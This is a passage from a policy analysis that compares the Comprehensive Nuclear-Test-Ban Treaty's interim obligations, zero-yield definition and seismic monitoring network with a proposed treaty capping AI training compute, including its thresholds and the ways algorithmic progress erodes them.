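Lawyers disagree about whether a nuclear test would breach the duty. Kimball treats the matter as settled and holds that all signatories must respect the treaty's central purpose. Carlson (2019) writes that most people think the duty covers testing, but that this is "not universally accepted". He also thinks it is debatable whether the test ban has become customary international law, which is unwritten and binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

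Gragl and Fitzmaurice, in *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, call Article 18 one of the convention's most opaque provisions. Klabbers, in *How to defeat a treaty's object and purpose pending entry into force*, argues that the article works well for treaties that resemble contracts and poorly for treaties that lay down general rules. If a state agrees to hand over a ship and sinks it before the treaty takes effect, there is nothing left to hand over. But a state that tests a bomb the month before a test ban takes effect can still obey the ban from then on, so a strict reading of Article 18 would permit the test. Klabbers considers this traditional reading insufficient for rule-making treaties and would look instead at the intent apparent from a state's conduct.

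The strict reading seems wrong for the CTBT. A state keeps what it learns from a test, and the treaty exists partly to stop states from learning it. A test by a major power would probably also lead others to test and end any prospect of ratification. In September 2016 the five established nuclear powers jointly declared that any nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and the UN Security Council took note of the declaration in a resolution that month. Any of the five would find it awkward to argue the opposite now.

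The United States has signed but never ratified the Vienna Convention, and France never signed it. However, *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention* (Rydberg, 2024) treats Article 18 as customary law, which applies to both countries anyway. American governments have behaved accordingly. After the Senate rejected the CTBT in 1999, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright assured other governments that the United States would still honour its obligations as a signatory.

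A signatory can end the duty with a short letter. In May 2002 the United States wrote to the UN that it did not intend to join the treaty creating the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000. A CTBT signatory could send a similar letter and test the next day. If the CTBT were in force, a party would have to give six months' notice before withdrawing and explain which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

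The United States has moved some way towards such a letter. In 2025 it cast the only vote against a resolution on the CTBT in a UN General Assembly committee, explaining that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification" (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Nuclear Testing*). The word "currently" leaves open the possibility of joining later, so the United States probably still has the duty.

Only states that had not signed the treaty are known to have tested since it opened for signature. This may mostly show that states which expect to test do not sign, rather than that signing restrains states. India and Pakistan, for example, stayed out partly because they wanted to remain free to test.

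### What works before entry into force

In November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission, which runs the International Monitoring System and sends them its data. They pay for it although the treaty does not yet bind them. Other parts of the treaty cannot operate yet:

| Works now | Waits for entry into force |
|---|---|
| The Preparatory Commission and its staff | The treaty's own governing bodies |
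| Monitoring stations and data sharing | On-site inspections |
| Public statements about what the stations recorded | The formal procedure for demanding an explanation |
| Political condemnation of a test | Formal decisions on whether a state has complied |

In February 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly tested a weapon at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. China denied the charge. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira report that the monitoring network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time of the alleged test, but that they were too weak for it to assess their cause with confidence. The organisation cannot pursue the matter further because the treaty is not in force. If it were, and both countries had joined, the United States could have demanded an explanation and asked for an inspection of the site.

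The norm against testing does not depend on the CTBT entering into force. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first test in 2006, although the country had never signed the treaty. But treaties that are in force have also supported the norm. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that the United States is a party to the partial ban of 1963 and to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground tests above 150 kilotons. Russia is also a party to both. If the two countries abandoned the CTBT, they would still be legally required to keep their tests underground and within the 150-kiloton limit.

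The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) adds political pressure against testing. In 1995 its members agreed to extend it indefinitely as part of a package that included a commitment to conclude the CTBT by 1996. *Nuclear Powers' Disarmament Obligation* (2013) describes a special link between the two treaties, in which ratifying the CTBT counts as a first practical step towards the disarmament that the NPT requires. A nuclear power that resumed testing would therefore anger many states besides its rivals, including many that gave up nuclear weapons in return for this promise. No treaty in force creates similar pressure to limit AI training.

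### Russia's withdrawal of ratification

Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in the autumn of 2023, but it remains a signatory and has kept its national legislation for implementing the treaty. Russian officials justified the move by pointing out that the United States had signed in 1996 and still not ratified. They added that Russia was prepared to resume testing if the Americans did.

Withdrawing its ratification changed Russia's legal position little. Russia still has a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and it can no longer argue that the long delay has released it, because only states that have ratified can make that argument. The larger effects were political. Entry into force now needs one more ratification, and Russia has shown that a state can take back its consent before a treaty enters into force. In any agreement with a long ratification period, early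 ratifications may therefore be withdrawn before the late ones arrive.

The episode also damaged the norm against testing, though less than a test would have. States at the NPT's meetings could not agree on how to respond. The European Union wanted members to "strongly regret" the withdrawal, while the non-aligned states were reluctant to criticise Russia and more worried about American talk of testing.

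### Applying the treaty provisionally

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows states to apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force. States that agree to this must carry out the terms they apply, whereas Article 18 imposes only a vague duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. States began provisionally applying the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in July 1992, nearly four months before it formally entered into force, and inspections started at once.

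Supporters of the CTBT have proposed provisional application as a way around Annex 2. Willing states could agree among themselves to start inspections and compliance decisions now, while the holdouts decide whether to ratify. Carlson, who examined ways to bring the treaty's provisions into force, observes that its legal status has lagged behind its operational progress.

Provisional application, however, binds only the states that accept it. Britain and France might, but their conduct is not in dispute. Inspectors could visit Lop Nor only if China agreed. An American president who provisionally applied a treaty that the Senate had voted down would also start a constitutional quarrel. The proposal would make more difference to a new treaty, whose negotiators could write provisional application into the text before anybody signed.

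### Two limits that held without ratification

The United States and the Soviet Union observed two nuclear treaties that they had not ratified, much as states have done with the CTBT. One of the two later entered into force, but the other never did.

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. Its 150-kiloton limit was to apply from March 1976. Neither side had ratified the treaty by then, but both announced that they would observe the limit. The Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, after negotiators had added a new protocol on verification.

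For more than 14 years after signature, the limit depended on restraint alone, and the arguments about compliance were bitter. American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding 150 kilotons, while many seismologists thought the officials were overestimating the size of the Soviet tests. This dispute was holding up ratification, but the treaty required the two sides to exchange geological data about their test sites only once it was ratified. The data would have helped each side estimate the size of the other's explosions and could have calmed the dispute.

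SALT II limited long-range missiles and bombers. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, but Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Ronald Reagan had attacked the treaty as a candidate, and in 1981 his administration told Moscow that the United States did not intend to join. That ended any American duty under Article 18. Reagan nevertheless promised in 1982 not to undercut the treaty's limits if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, and in 1985 he ordered a missile submarine dismantled to stay within them. The United States did not exceed the limits until November 1986, when it put one more bomber equipped with cruise missiles into service.

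| | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | SALT II | CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1974 | 1979 | 1996 |
| Main obstacle to ratification | American doubts about verification | Afghanistan, then Reagan's opposition | Nine Annex 2 states |
| Observance before ratification | From 1976 to 1990, with disputes | Until 1986, with disputes | Continues, with disputes |
| Outcome | Entered into force in 1990 | Never entered into force | Not in force |

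SALT II suggests that the law deserves little credit when states observe a treaty that is not in force. The United States kept to the main limits for about five years after disowning the treaty, presumably because it expected to gain more from Soviet restraint than from extra weapons of its own. The signed text was still useful because it gave both sides agreed numbers to observe, which separate promises of "restraint" would not have done.

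The Soviet Union also observed the treaty only partly in the interim. It had about 2,500 missile launchers and bombers in 1979 and would have had to cut them to 2,250, but it never made those cuts. Before a treaty binds them, states seem more willing to refrain from something new than to give up what they already have. This is mildly encouraging for a limit on future training runs, and less so for an AI agreement that would also require developers to surrender chips or move them into monitored facilities.

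### What signature could do for AI

If the United States and China signed a treaty limiting large training runs, each would have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification was pending. But the duty would apply to states, and companies do most frontier training. McNamara, of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, notes that governments develop and maintain nuclear weapons themselves, while private industry has a much stronger role in AI. In 1992 the American government could stop American testing by stopping its own laboratories, but it could not stop a company's training run just by signing a treaty.

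The law on state responsibility widens the gap. Article 18 forbids certain acts by states, and a private company's conduct does not normally count as its government's own. A government that merely watched a company exceed the limit could argue that it had committed no such act. That argument would be weaker if the government had paid for the training run or supplied the computers.

Article I of the CTBT, as reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), covers private conduct by requiring each party to "prohibit and prevent" nuclear explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. That obligation begins only when the treaty enters into force. The delay has done little harm because no company has a nuclear weapon to test. In an AI treaty, the same delay would leave the main actors, which are companies, unrestricted throughout the interim period.

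An AI limit would therefore need domestic law from the day of signature. Parliaments often tie the legislation that carries out a treaty to the treaty's start date. Canada passed its *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998) two years after signing, and in June 2026 the schedule to the Act that contains the treaty was still not in force. If an AI law waited for its treaty in this way, companies would be free to train in the meantime. A statute that set its own start date would avoid the problem, and it could stay in force if the treaty ran into trouble, as Russia's implementing legislation has done.

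One oversized training run could defeat an AI treaty's purpose, depending on what it produced. If the purpose were to prevent the creation of superintelligence, a run that created a superintelligence would defeat it completely, more plainly than any single nuclear test could defeat the CTBT's purpose. A run slightly over 10²⁴ FLOP that produced an ordinary chatbot would not, at least on a strict reading. The duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose would therefore be clearest for runs whose danger people might recognise only afterwards, and vague for runs that merely exceeded the compute threshold, which inspectors could check in advance. The signatories could fix this with a joint statement, like the one in 2016, declaring that any run above the threshold would defeat the treaty's purpose.

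A better remedy would be to apply the threshold provisionally from signature. Governments would then have to observe an exact number instead of a general duty open to dispute. They would still need domestic law, because provisional application binds the state but gives it no new powers over companies.

### The instruments that exist so far

No government has yet had an AI treaty of this kind to sign. Three instruments from the autumn of 2026 are the nearest things to one, and none of them limits training runs. They can be placed on a scale that runs from a statement of intent to a treaty in force:

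| Instrument | Who made the commitment | Legal effect | Limit on training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | None | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Governments and companies | None | No |
| US–China incident channel, agreed September 2026 | Two governments | None that they have announced | No |
| A signed AI treaty | States | Duty not to defeat its purpose | If the text sets one |
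| An AI treaty applied provisionally or in force | States | Duty to carry out its terms | If the text sets one |

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of controls. The companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. None of the four layers caps the size of a training run or requires a company to delay one.

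An American executive order from June does not limit training either, because the access it encourages comes after the training run is over. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts.

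Both governments and companies have signed the Paris Call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies, and noted that the declaration was still open. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The United States and China were on neither list. OpenAI and Anthropic were on both, but Google, Meta and xAI were not.

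The wording changed along with the names. The Canadian version calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. All signatories to a treaty accept one authentic text. These versions did not need that precision, because "signing" a political declaration does not trigger Article 18.

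One passage of the Paris Call concerns training and commits developers to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". These mechanisms would be useful in a pause, but the text does not state when a developer must use them, and it sets no compute threshold or limit on the number or timing of training runs. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained the declaration lacked teeth.

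The US–China channel is the least developed of the three on paper, but it involves the two governments whose signatures a training limit would need most. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that they made no formal AI agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen that month,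 they agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work.

The closest nuclear counterpart to the channel between Washington and Beijing is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to install. The hotline didn't limit any weapons, and the partial test ban followed within two months. But by then the two governments had been negotiating a test ban for almost five years. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only to exchange views, and neither has publicly proposed an agreement to limit training runs.

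## What is forbidden and what stays allowed

If the United States and China ever negotiate a limit on training runs, they will have to agree on exactly what it forbids. The CTBT's negotiators argued for more than a year and a half about what their treaty would forbid. The terms they settled on let the established nuclear powers do almost everything they needed to keep their arsenals working, which made the halt to testing much easier to accept.

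### Zero yield

The CTBT forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define a nuclear explosion. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), an American study of the treaty's technical consequences, the term's meaning comes from the negotiating record and from what the parties understood at the time.

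Kimball (2025), in *Trump's Nuclear Test Rhetoric and Reality*, reports that the nuclear-weapon states count any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction as a test. When a plutonium or uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes more than one further split on average, the reaction grows by itself and the material is supercritical. If each causes fewer than one, the reaction dies out and the material is subcritical. This definition of a test is usually called zero yield, although even a subcritical experiment releases a little nuclear energy.

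Subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, are therefore legal. Hydronuclear experiments are not, because they go slightly past the critical point, though they typically release no more nuclear energy than the chemical explosive supplies. Outsiders can hardly tell the two apart, and the National Research Council thought even inspectors at the site might struggle to.

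Governments have defined forbidden tests in their own favour before. During the halt of 1958 to 1961, American laboratories found safety problems in warheads already in production and carried out 46 hydronuclear experiments to solve them. Eisenhower had decided that experiments releasing no more energy than a pound of high explosive were not weapon tests. Soviet scientists ran about 90 hydronuclear experiments up to 1990, and a Russian minister later left such experiments out of the official catalogue of tests. Russia has used the term "hydronuclear" for yields of up to 100 kilograms of TNT, while the American limit was 2 kilograms.

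When the CTBT talks began in 1994, each of the five established nuclear powers wanted the treaty to permit the small tests that suited it. They bargained in private, but *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives the limits they reportedly had in mind. The table lists these limits beside the National Research Council's estimates of what a state with long test experience could gain from tests of each size.

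| Yield in TNT equivalent | Limits that governments sought in this range | What an experienced state could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Subcritical only | None | Limited insight into advanced designs |
| Under 1 ton | United States (1.8 kg), Britain (about 45 kg) | Safety tests and checks on some simple designs |
| 1 to 100 tons | Russia (10 tons) | Some low-yield weapons |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | France (100–300 tons), perhaps China (500 tons) | Proof tests of compact weapons |
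| 1 to 10 kilotons | None | Low-yield thermonuclear weapons |

China officially refused to discuss numbers. It asked for a ban on any weapon test that releases nuclear energy, because it feared that it lacked the technology for hydronuclear tests, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. It also wanted an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions.

The limit ended up at zero partly because states without nuclear weapons would not accept a higher one. Their opposition hardened in June 1995, when France announced that it would resume testing and news emerged that the Pentagon wanted to allow tests of up to 500 tons. JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the American government, then concluded that tests below a kiloton would do little for the safety of the stockpile. According to the Acronym Institute, this finding and public anger at France persuaded Clinton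 to choose a true zero. In August France confirmed that it would accept the same standard, and Britain followed in September.

The nuclear powers at first avoided defining what was banned, to leave room for small tests. India proposed a definition in June 1995, but its wording would have banned a type of fusion experiment that India wanted to pursue and allowed the peaceful nuclear explosions it said it opposed. Western delegations preferred a short Australian text with no definition, and that text prevailed, according to UNIDIR.

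Leaving the term undefined has caused problems. The State Department holds that all parties understood the treaty to require zero yield, yet the United States has accused both Russia and China of secret low-yield tests. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing* urges the three governments to confirm that they adhere to zero yield and to discuss how each understands its own moratorium. Even a single government can be unclear about which tests it means. After Trump threatened in October 2025 to resume testing, his energy secretary said the president had meant subcritical experiments, which the United States already conducts.

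### How the laboratories replaced testing

The United States could accept a ban on all nuclear test explosions because it was building a substitute for testing. Under the Stockpile Stewardship Program, its weapons laboratories maintain the warheads without exploding any. Scientists model the warheads on computers and check the models against records from about a thousand past tests. They also take X-ray images of imploding mock-ups and use subcritical experiments to study how plutonium behaves under pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists 28 subcritical experiments between 1997 and August 2014.

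The stewardship programme turned out to be more useful for maintaining old warheads than the small tests that Washington had wanted to keep. The laboratories' leaders told the National Research Council that they would rather spend the money on stewardship than on hydronuclear experiments, even if they were free to conduct them. According to Kimball, the Energy Department still held in 2025 that it did not need explosive tests.

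Stewardship gives a state confidence only in designs close to those it has already tested, so a moratorium restricts a newcomer much more than a state with a long test record. By 2012 all five established powers had maintained their arsenals without testing, and Russia and China had modernised theirs. France had used its last tests to validate a robust warhead design that it could build later without further explosions.

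Critics considered the permitted work a loophole. Indonesia proposed banning simulation and laboratory tests, and Iran wanted the test sites closed. Evans notes in *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT?* that the treaty still covers neither subcritical nor simulated tests. The critics have a point if the aim is disarmament. But the nuclear powers would probably have refused a treaty that closed the loophole, because they wanted to use the permitted work to preserve their weapons.

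### The thresholds in the draft AI agreement

A limit on AI training has no natural zero, unlike a ban on nuclear tests, where a chain reaction either grows or dies out. Models generally become more capable as training compute rises, and no known point separates safe runs from dangerous ones. Negotiators would have to choose a number, as their predecessors did in 1974 when they limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a precedent Scher and colleagues cite. Judging by the CTBT talks, each government would probably favour a number that suits its own industry.

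The draft by Scher and colleagues sets three thresholds:

| Size of run | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed | Models of this size seemed harmless in 2025 |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor | The authorities can follow progress |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Leaves a margin below the level expected to be dangerous |
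| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Prevents large changes to existing models |

Sixteen H100 chips using a fast, low-precision number format could reach the lowest threshold in about a week. Few hobbyists own that many chips, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to cross it by accident. For runs in the monitored band, developers would have to hand over their code, give inspectors access to their data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and give written approval. A technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, but either government could veto them.

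The separate cap on post-training exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and published many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall the published models, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them substantially.

The draft counts any computation that adjusts a model's parameters as training. This makes it clearer than the CTBT, which leaves "explosion" undefined, but the ban would also take away much more. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the draft's limit would be less than a hundredth of what leading developers already use.

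### How capability can grow under a fixed cap

Training compute is only one source of capability. Developers can also find better algorithms, which here include better training data and model designs, so that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model.

Post-training can also make models much more capable. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model, according to *AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, brought as large a gain on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models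 without reasoning. The draft's cap would stop the largest post-training runs, but a good new technique might need much less compute than the cap allows.

Capability can also grow through inference, without further training. Many models do better when they run longer on a problem, and an operator can run many copies at once. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for frontier models, so a fixed budget buys far more inference than it used to.

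The draft does not cap inference. Scher and colleagues argued that the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough for running them to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement looks weaker now. Contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier, which Epoch AI reads as a sign that AI is helping them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect, and perhaps all of it. Inspectors would then have to check what existing models are working on, which is harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

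### How fast a cap loses its effect

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of *a* each year, then after *t* years a training run at the cap performs as well as a run *aᵗ* times larger would have at the start. It matches a run ten times larger when *aᵗ* = 10, which takes *t* = 1/log₁₀(*a*) years. If *a* is 3, this takes about 2.1 years. Matching a run a hundred times larger takes twice as long.

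| Yearly efficiency gain (*a*) | Years to match a run 10 times larger | Years to match a run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Scher and colleagues use 3× per year for algorithmic progress, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that give roughly 3× to 4×. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is about 10× once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the high estimate.

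The estimates vary so much because researchers have few models to compare and often don't know how much compute went into them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones while using less compute, and found yearly gains ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold. The median was about 10-fold, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

A hundredfold gain would undermine the draft's thresholds, because the ban is set at 100 times the monitored threshold. A run too small to need approval could then do what a run at the legal maximum did at the start. This would take about four years if *a* is 3 and two years if *a* is 10. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

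Setting the cap far below the frontier does delay further advances for a while. The largest existing models, which would stay in use, were trained with more than 100 times the permitted compute. Until models trained under the cap catch up, they will mostly reproduce abilities that existing models already have. This is still a problem if those abilities are dangerous when more people have them, but a smaller one than new abilities would be.

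The cap might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more in larger runs. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, it estimates that a decade of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, whereas an earlier estimate that ignored scale put the gain at 22,000-fold. If much of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from larger runs, a cap would stop that part. Epoch AI takes the argument seriously but notes that the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude from tiny experiments.

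Better data may matter more than either change. Ho thinks it accounts for most of the progress, partly through distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation would help capped runs catch up with existing models but would do much less to help them surpass those models.

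Automated research could have the opposite effect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that researchers short of compute could extrapolate better from small experiments, design experiments that use less compute, or look for improvements that need no experiments. A value of 3 therefore seems a reasonable guess under a cap if people do most of the research, but it could be much too low if AI systems do it.

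### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would slow the progress of algorithms by restricting research on making general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on spreading training across many small sites, and on designing better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research governments monitor and which they ban. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

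Restricting research has some precedent. Under a 1946 American law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. The CTBT did not restrict research, but an AI agreement that followed its example would be less safe. AI researchers who find a better algorithm can use it to train a better model below the cap and test the result, whereas weapons scientists who simulate a radically new warhead still cannot be confident that it works without exploding it.

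Checking compliance would be hard. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, auditors inside AI companies and automated reviews of code. According to an analysis he cites, developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ FLOP, for around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. They also fall below the draft's thresholds for monitoring both chips and training runs, so inspectors would have to find the researchers by other means.

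Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a larger cluster to test them, which inspectors could spot more easily. Inspectors would also have a small group of people to watch, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands can advance the frontier. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. AI systems that do research would be easier to copy and hide than human researchers, but intrusive monitoring of them would raise fewer legal objections.

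Even imperfect research limits would be worth having. If they cut *a* from 3 to 1.5, a capped run would take 5.7 years instead of 2.1 to match one ten times larger. Timing is the greater difficulty, because a company or government can stop large training runs by announcement, while banning research requires new laws, a body to interpret them and probably foreign inspectors. A voluntary halt would therefore probably begin with a compute cap alone, and better algorithms would start to weaken it immediately.

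### What developers would give up

Under Stockpile Stewardship, halting nuclear tests sacrificed little because old warheads still did their job. AI developers, by contrast, compete mainly by releasing better models, and their leads are short. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capability index, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. With the frontier rising by 14 points a year, a two-point lead equals less than two months of progress.

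Short leads matter less if all developers halt together, because their current models would keep roughly the same positions. Those models would still have a great deal of unused value, since businesses could find new uses for them and developers could build specialised products on them. Falling prices have repeatedly made existing capabilities affordable for more people. Developers would also save the cost of the largest training runs, which Epoch AI says has been rising 3.5-fold each year.

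This is a good argument as far as users are concerned, but the draft's research limits would weaken it. *The Price of Progress* attributes falling prices to economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. The limits would restrict work on AI chips and inference algorithms, so prices would probably fall more slowly. Developers and their investors, meanwhile, have paid for ever larger training runs, presumably because they expect better models, and steady sales of current models may not repay that spending.

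Negotiators could make the halt less burdensome by setting the cap at the size of the largest training runs so far. Developers could then keep replacing their models with better ones of the same size, much as the nuclear powers kept modernising their weapons within the designs they had tested. But such a cap would give up the hundredfold margin in the draft, and every improvement in algorithms would advance the frontier from the start.

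## Detecting an explosion and detecting a training run

Under any cap, each government would want to know whether developers in other countries were complying. How well it could find out depends on the observability of training, or how easily outsiders can learn about training from the traces it leaves.

Observers detect an event when they notice that something happened, identify it when they work out what it was, and attribute it when they establish who did it. They can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the South Atlantic. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere typically produce such a flash, but experts still disagree about whether this was one, and no state has admitted to causing it.

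### How the test-ban network detects explosions

A nuclear explosion can leave traces in rock, water and air, so the International Monitoring System uses four types of station:

| Type | Planned stations | What it records | Tests it is best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves in the ground | Underground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans | Underwater |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound too low for people to hear | In the atmosphere |
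| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | Any test that releases them |

Another 16 laboratories, which analyse radionuclide samples, bring the planned total to 337. Eleven stations are enough to monitor the oceans because water carries sound for thousands of kilometres. Radionuclide stations provide the best proof that an explosion was nuclear, since chemical explosives produce no radioactive material. But the wind may take days to carry the material to a station, and a well-sealed underground test may release none.

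Underground tests are the main concern today, so the seismic stations matter most. A computer compares the average shaking at a station over a short, recent interval with the average over a longer one, and registers a signal when the ratio passes a set level. Other computers then search for a time and place that would explain the signals from several stations, and analysts review the results. A weak event goes undetected if its waves are no stronger than the background noise. Many stations therefore use an array of sensors, whose signals add up while random noise partly cancels out. In theory, 16 sensors improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 4, the square root of 16. The gain is smaller in practice, according to seismologist Ivan Kitov's *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026).

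The network's planners aimed to detect explosions of about 1 kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) puts the current limit at about 0.5 kilotons, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This figure is for the network as a whole. The limit varies from place to place on land, and hydroacoustic stations can detect much smaller explosions in the open ocean.

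Seismologists identify an event partly by comparing different kinds of waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two masses of rock slip past each other, which produces stronger sideways waves. The comparison works well for fairly large events. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near China's Lop Nor test site looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests. The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reports that Floyd has rejected social media claims that two seismic events in Iran in late 2024 were secret tests.

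### Small and muffled explosions

Below half a kiloton, the monitoring network can detect some events that it cannot identify. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Conference on Disarmament that the network registers extremely small events but cannot always determine their origin with today's technology. By the National Research Council's estimates, an experienced state could use some of the tests that are detected but not identified to develop weapons.

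A state can also try to make a larger test look small by decoupling, which means exploding the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the waves that reach the surrounding rock. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried this during the Cold War, and Kitov writes that one muffled Soviet explosion escaped seismic observation outside the country. But the tester has to find suitable rock, dig the cavity without attracting attention, and stop radioactive gas from leaking through cracks.

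Better analysis can lower the detection limit. Kitov searched the network's recordings of a region in western China for signals shaped like those of earlier events in the same places. This method can reveal events about a tenth as strong as the usual limit. For three days in June 2020, the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin listed one event in the region. Kitov's search produced 30, though analysts had not yet checked them. Twenty fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests that most came from mining and other industry. A more sensitive search gives analysts many more weak events to explain, with little information about each.

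### The disputed event of June 2020

The American accusation that China tested a weapon on 22 June 2020 concerns an event of this size. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, made it in a speech at the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026. The *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026) reproduces the speech, in which he said that China had used decoupling to hide its tests and had prepared for tests of hundreds of tons. Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

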